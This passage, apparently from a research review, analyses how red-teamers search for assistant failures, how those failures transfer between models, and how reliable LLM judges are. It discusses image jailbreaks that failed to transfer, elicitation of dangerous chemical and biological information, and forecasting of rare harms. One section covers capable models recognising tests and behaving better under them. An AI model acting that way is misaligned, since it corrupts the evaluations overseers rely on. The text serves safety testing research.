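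2. A generator writes a question of each kind about a particular passage.
3. A filter rejects questions that the transcript can't answer, that ask for opinions, or that sound like an exam.
4. The assistant answers the questions.
5. A judge sees only the transcript, the question and the answer. It scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

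The search runs for 20 rounds per transcript. To balance kinds of question that have already produced failures against kinds it has hardly tried, the program gives the planner a score for each kind d:

score(d) = μ + √(ln N / k),

where μ is the failure rate so far on that kind (a near miss counts as half a failure), k is the number of questions of that kind, and N is the total number of questions. Suppose the search has asked 100 questions. A kind with five failures in 25 questions scores 0.2 + 0.43 = 0.63, while a kind with one failure in four scores 0.25 + 1.07 = 1.32. The planner therefore has more reason to try the second kind again.

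In a comparison on five transcripts, 7.1% of the questions from the full search caused failures, compared with 2.9% when the program chose the kinds of reasoning at random. The score seems to matter little, since the search still reached 6.2% without it, and the difference from 7.1% could be due to chance.

### What carried over between assistants

Khairy and colleagues then asked each assistant the questions that the other two had failed. The lift in this table compares the transfer rate with the failure rate from a search run directly on the assistant in the second column.

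| Questions found on | Then put to | Transfer rate | Failure rate in direct search | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2-chat | 20% | 5.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.2-chat | 17% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | 51% | 10.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1-mini | 54% | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | 33% | 10.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 53% | 15.3% | 3.5 |

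The team describes transfer as strongly asymmetric, because the strongest assistant's failures recurred on weaker ones far more often than the reverse. Most of this asymmetry follows from the assistants' different failure rates. If two models answer the same set of questions, the lift is the same in both directions:

P(strong fails | weak fails) / P(strong fails) = P(weak fails | strong fails) / P(weak fails).

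The transfer rate from one model to another, divided by the second model's failure rate, should be the same in both directions. Both ratios equal the share of questions that both models fail, divided by the product of their failure rates. The transfer rate from GPT-5.2-chat to GPT-4.1-mini was 54%. Multiplying it by the ratio of their failure rates, 5.2/15.3, predicts a rate of 18% in the other direction, and the measured rate was 17%. For GPT-4.1, the predicted rate is 26% and the measured rate was 20%. The rule is only approximate here because each search produced its own questions.

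The 5.2% baseline already comes from a directed search. Questions of random kinds would cause failures less often, so the lift over them would be higher. The comparison on five transcripts appears to have used the strongest assistant, which failed on 2.9% of questions of random kinds, and the lift over that rate would be about 6 or 7.

The team also searched the strongest assistant directly, so their results give a rare estimate of how many failures a search of weaker assistants would miss. GPT-4.1 gave acceptable answers to 49% of the 177 questions that the strongest assistant failed, and GPT-4.1-mini to 46%. A tester who relied on either weaker assistant would have missed about half of these known failures.

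Chance may account for some of these misses, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Khairy and colleagues do not report how often an assistant failed again when asked a question it had already failed. Their totals for each assistant add up only if they counted every original failure without rerunning the question. If GPT-5.2-chat failed only 60% of these questions on a second attempt, a transfer rate of 20% would be a third of what a perfect proxy could achieve.

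They also tested two models from other companies on the questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 44% to 54% of them, depending on which assistant had failed first, and Llama-3.3-70B failed 62% to 67%. The team did not run a search on either model, so they had no baseline for calculating the lift. All five models failed the same 124 of the 1,047 questions.

### Whether the weaker assistant saved any work

With transfer rates of 17% to 20%, a tester needs only five or six answers from the strongest assistant to find each failure, compared with 19 in a direct search. But the tester first has to find failures on a weaker assistant. For each failure found on the strongest assistant, this takes about 50 questions to GPT-4.1 (1/(0.101 × 0.20)) or about 38 to GPT-4.1-mini (1/(0.153 × 0.17)).

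| Per failure found on GPT-5.2-chat | Direct search | Through GPT-4.1 | Through GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to write | 19 | 50 | 38 |
| Answers from the weaker assistant | 0 | 50 | 38 |
| Answers from GPT-5.2-chat | 19 | 5 | 6 |
| Answers to judge | 19 | 55 | 44 |

GPT-5.2 wrote and judged the questions in every search, including those on the weaker assistants, and judging accounted for most of the text the models processed. Searching on GPT-4.1-mini first saves 13 answers from the strongest assistant but adds 25 judgements and 19 new questions. Even if the weaker assistant's answers and the extra questions took no compute, the method would save compute only if a judgement took less than about half the compute of an answer. This is unlikely because the judge also has to read the whole transcript, so the direct search was almost certainly more efficient for this target.

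A weak model can save work as a proxy if its failures have already been found. Khairy and colleagues published their questions, so the developer of a new assistant can try them without repeating the search. The proxy can also save work when checking an answer takes little compute, as when a program runs code against tests.

A smaller judge would reduce the compute, but it might overlook many failures. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a frontier model about 80 times their size, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each model was given 32 attempts at a task by the small model Qwen3.5-9B and had to pick one that had succeeded. On the easier of two sets of tasks, a random pick was right 42% of the time and a perfect judge would have been right 85% of the time. The small models were right 54% and 55% of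 the time, and GLM-5.2 was right 65% of the time. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its own 32 attempts as successes, although only one had succeeded.

### Errors by the judge

The strong judge in the meeting study also makes mistakes. Khairy and colleagues tested it on 90 answers that three runs of a different company's model had rated. The judge caught 81% of the bad answers, and 85% of the answers it flagged were bad.

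The 85% figure may be too high for the search itself, because the team had deliberately damaged many of the 90 answers, and real failures are much rarer. Suppose the judge catches 81% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. Given the recorded failure rates, 37% of GPT-5.2-chat's recorded failures would then be false alarms, compared with 11% of GPT-4.1-mini's. False alarms could lower or raise the transfer rate. Random ones would lower it, because few would recur on a second assistant. But if the judge misreads a passage of the transcript, it may mark every assistant wrong on the same question, which would raise the rate.

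A judge can also overlook mistakes that it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models' answers as the answer key for marking other models' multiple-choice tests. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially large when the judge and the model it marked came from the same company. In the meeting study, the judge and the strongest assistant are both versions of GPT-5.2, so the search may have missed failures that the two share.

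### Predicting one model's failures from other models

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) tried to predict a model's weaknesses from other models' results. He collected the results of 18 models on 2,664 tasks in mathematics, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. He kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed, and grouped them mainly by which models failed them. A coding task and a history question could fall into the same group if the same models failed both.

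To test the predictions, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and predicted which groups the omitted model would fail at least half the time. He measured accuracy as the chance that a group the model failed ranked above one it passed, so guessing would score 0.5. Copying the results of the most similar model scored 0.88 on average, and a majority vote of the other models scored 0.74. Using the five most similar models scored 0.84 on average, but the scores for individual models ranged from 0.51 to 1.00.

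Saban attributes the low scores to gaps in the data, since 12 of the models had results on only three of the six sets of tasks. The high scores may partly come from faulty scoring. If a faulty test marked the recent models wrong on the same tasks, their results would be easy to predict from one another. All four recent models failed the same 356 of the 500 general knowledge questions and the same 453 of the 500 tasks in one coding set, which together make up 97% of the tasks that all four failed. The models are unlikely to be this weak, because they failed 93% to 100% of the questions about business governance, while the older Llama-3 70B failed only 7%.

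These predictions are also for groups of tasks, so a tester can't use them to choose which question to try. Saban doesn't claim that groups built from weaker models would apply to much stronger ones, and cites research in which such predictions became less accurate for stronger models.

His tests of coding agents show how much a faulty judge can distort a comparison. In one group of simulated attacks, a language-model judge marked 73% to 100% of the attacks on three models as successful. The test environment recorded no network commands, so none of the attacks had succeeded. A tester who trusted the judge would have wrongly concluded that these failures transferred almost perfectly between models.

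### What a correlation means for a search

*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) measured how often four small models failed the same programming tasks. The measure was the correlation φ, which is 1 if two models fail exactly the same tasks and 0 if their failures are unrelated. The average φ was 0.29 for working out a program's input and 0.52 for writing code.

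If both models fail a share p of the tasks, the transfer rate is

p + φ(1 − p).

The small models failed roughly half the code-writing tasks, so a correlation of 0.52 gives a transfer rate of about 76%. The lift is about 1.5 because the target fails often. If two models each failed 1% of tasks with the same correlation, the transfer rate would be about 52% and the lift about 52.

A weak proxy cannot reach such a high lift with a reliable target. The lift cannot exceed one divided by the proxy's failure rate, and it reaches that limit only if the proxy fails wherever the target does. A proxy that fails half of all tasks can at most double the rate at which testers find target failures. If the target fails 1% of the tasks and this proxy fails all of those too, φ is still only about 0.1. The correlations between four small models are therefore weak evidence of how closely a small model's failures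 match those of a much stronger one.

Faisal and colleagues also found that shared failures were harder to fix. They gave one model advice written from another model's mistakes. The advice corrected 47% of the failures that only the advised model had made, and 21% of those that both models had made. Chance could explain part of this difference. They ran each model once per task, and a failure that only one model makes is more likely to be bad luck that a second run would not repeat. The result gives testers a reason to start with failures that several proxies share.

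Running the proxy several times would also separate its chance failures from its consistent ones. In Suvarna and colleagues' terminal tests, the better of the two small models solved 55% of the easier tasks on a single attempt and 84% at least once in 32 attempts. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.2 were 73% and 92%. A single failure by the small model is therefore weak evidence that a task is hard for it, let alone for the frontier model. Even a task that a small model fails repeatedly can be one that the stronger model usually solves. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26.

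The small models and GLM-5.2 failed in the same main ways: they repeated steps, disobeyed the instructions, and checked their work poorly. The small models did all three more often. Suvarna and colleagues take this as a sign that the models differ in how often they fail rather than in how they fail. This fits the assumption that weaker agents fail in related ways, but the categories are broad. Two models can both check their work poorly but fail on different tasks, and the study did not measure how many individual failures the small models shared with GLM-5.2.

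### When models give the same wrong answer

Some failures matter only if the target makes one particular mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
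| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. This is encouraging for a tester whose proxy is nearly as good as the target, but less so if the proxy is much weaker.

Errors in the answer key could explain some of the agreement among accurate models. When the key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will be marked as making the same mistake. The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their recorded mistakes that comes from the key. Models with different names can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both failed, though Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no public link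 between them.

Smaller studies also found shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model answered incorrectly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The Colombian study also shows how many failures a tester would lose by keeping only those that every model shares. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong together on only 1.6%. The best model was wrong on 9.5%. The tester would therefore discard at least 83% of the best model's failures, because some other model answered those questions correctly.

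### An attack that did not transfer

Some failures barely transfer even between similar models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) studied models that take both pictures and text. It tested whether altered images that made one or several of these models comply with harmful requests would also work on others. Despite a large effort, it found none that transferred broadly.

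Transfer partly succeeded when the two models had started from identical weights and one had then received more training. It failed when the models had gone through different numbers of training stages. This matches the experiments with agents, where an earlier version of the target was the best proxy.

The authors suggest that an image can succeed in so many ways that the search finds one that works only on the models it used. They doubt that adding more proxies would prevent this on its own, and think the search may need tighter limits. The previous section described a similar problem with very flexible image classifiers, whose individual quirks misled the search. The results are from 2024 and concern one kind of attack, so they do not show that newer models are safe from it.

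### Failures that need a capable model

A weaker proxy helps because it usually fails more often than the target. But some failures are more common in stronger models, a pattern researchers call *inverse scaling*. For example, a model asked to end a famous saying with an unusual word may write the familiar ending instead because it has memorised the saying. A smaller model that never learned the saying is less likely to make this mistake.

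Other failures require skill. Suppose a model must get six steps right to complete a harmful action. A model that succeeds at each step half the time will complete the action in 1.6% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 90% of the time will complete it in 53%. If both attempt the action equally often, the weaker model will look much safer. A tester who watched ten attempts would have an 85% chance of never seeing the weaker model complete the action, compared with about a one in 2,000 chance for the stronger model.

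A type of failure can also appear to grow with capability only because other failures become rarer. The meeting study counted fabricated action items, in which an assistant invents a task that nobody agreed to. GPT-5.2-chat made about 28 of these errors, GPT-4.1 about 29 and GPT-4.1-mini about 52, on similar numbers of questions. They made up 16% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures, compared with 8% for GPT-4.1 and 10% for GPT-4.1-mini, because GPT-5.2-chat made fewer mistakes of other kinds. Khairy and colleagues call fabricated action items the distinctive failure of GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest assistant, although it made them no more often than the others.

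Faults in the test can give the same false impression. In Saban's tests of longer conversations, GPT-5.4 failed nearly every attempt at 21 tasks that the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and three other models always passed. He suspects a fault in the software that ran the test, because no other model had trouble.

Testers can check whether a failure becomes more common with capability by running several models of increasing strength on the same conditions. This works only for kinds of failure they have already thought of, and it shows no trend if the failure rate is zero on every weaker model. Testers have to search the target itself to find the failures this method misses.

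### When a model recognises a test

A capable model can sometimes tell that a conversation is a test, and may then behave differently than it would in real use. This weakens the last step of the common procedure, in which testers give the target the inputs that made the proxy fail. Any failure is still genuine, but the target may pass only because it recognised the test.

Suppose a weaker model fails under 100 conditions, and the target would fail under 30 of them in real use. If the target recognises the test in 80% of the conditions and behaves well whenever it does, testers will see about six failures. They will calculate a transfer rate of 6% instead of 30% and dismiss 24 real failures as spurious. The weaker model might recognise fewer tests, so the difference in test recognition would look like a gain in safety.

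The problem could be worse for conditions found by a search, because a search can drift towards strange situations that no user would create. Khairy and colleagues filter out questions that sound like exam questions or contain too many conditions. They do this to keep the questions natural, but it should also give the assistant fewer clues. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did to test models before release, should help for the same reason.

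### Extrapolating from the target's own answers

Jones and colleagues use no proxy, which avoids the question of transfer. They test the target on a small set of queries and extrapolate to the much larger number it will receive in use.

The method relies on a query having some chance of causing a failure even when the model's first reply is fine. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, p. Sampling many replies is one way to measure it, but for most of their forecasts they use the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful reply, or to a key word in it. This takes a single pass through the model and gives a number for every query, even if none of them produces a failure.

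The next step is to work out how large p will be for the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a simple rule at the extreme end of the distribution:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The worst of n queries should be at about the point where S = 1/n, so

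ψₙ ≈ −(ln n + b)/a.

Every tenfold increase in n therefore adds the same amount to the score, and so divides −ln p by the same factor, which is 1.5 in this invented example. The first two rows come from a test with 1,000 queries, and the others are forecasts.

| Number of queries n | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it causes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
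| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A tester who tried 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, but would expect from the results that one query in 100,000 has a 1.7% chance of causing the behaviour each time someone sends it.

Risk can also build up from queries that are individually almost harmless. The probability of at least one failure in n queries is

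1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall chance by drawing probabilities from the measured distribution and its extrapolated tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the forecasts, the team generated up to 100,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information about each of 19 substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic developed them from.

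The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, that share rose to 86%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was less accurate and underestimated the probability 72% of the time. The method based on the ten highest scores underestimated it 34% of the time, so it was more likely to overestimate the probability, which is the safer error.

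The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts must have been very poor. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Jones and colleagues warn that a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set.

The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use, and that the ten highest scores show how the most extreme scores are distributed. The second assumption can fail, as importance sampling did in the two-region example. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that nearly always causes the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one. The other queries' scores would not reflect it, so the forecast could be far too low.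 Testers could find the phrase using a weaker model that also reacted to it, if they ran enough queries on that model or searched it well.

Testers must also name the behaviour in advance, and the quickest version requires access to the probabilities the target assigns to its words. A forecast does not identify which future query will cause a failure, although the highest-scoring test queries are a natural place to start looking. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide how to divide computing time between models that generate test queries.
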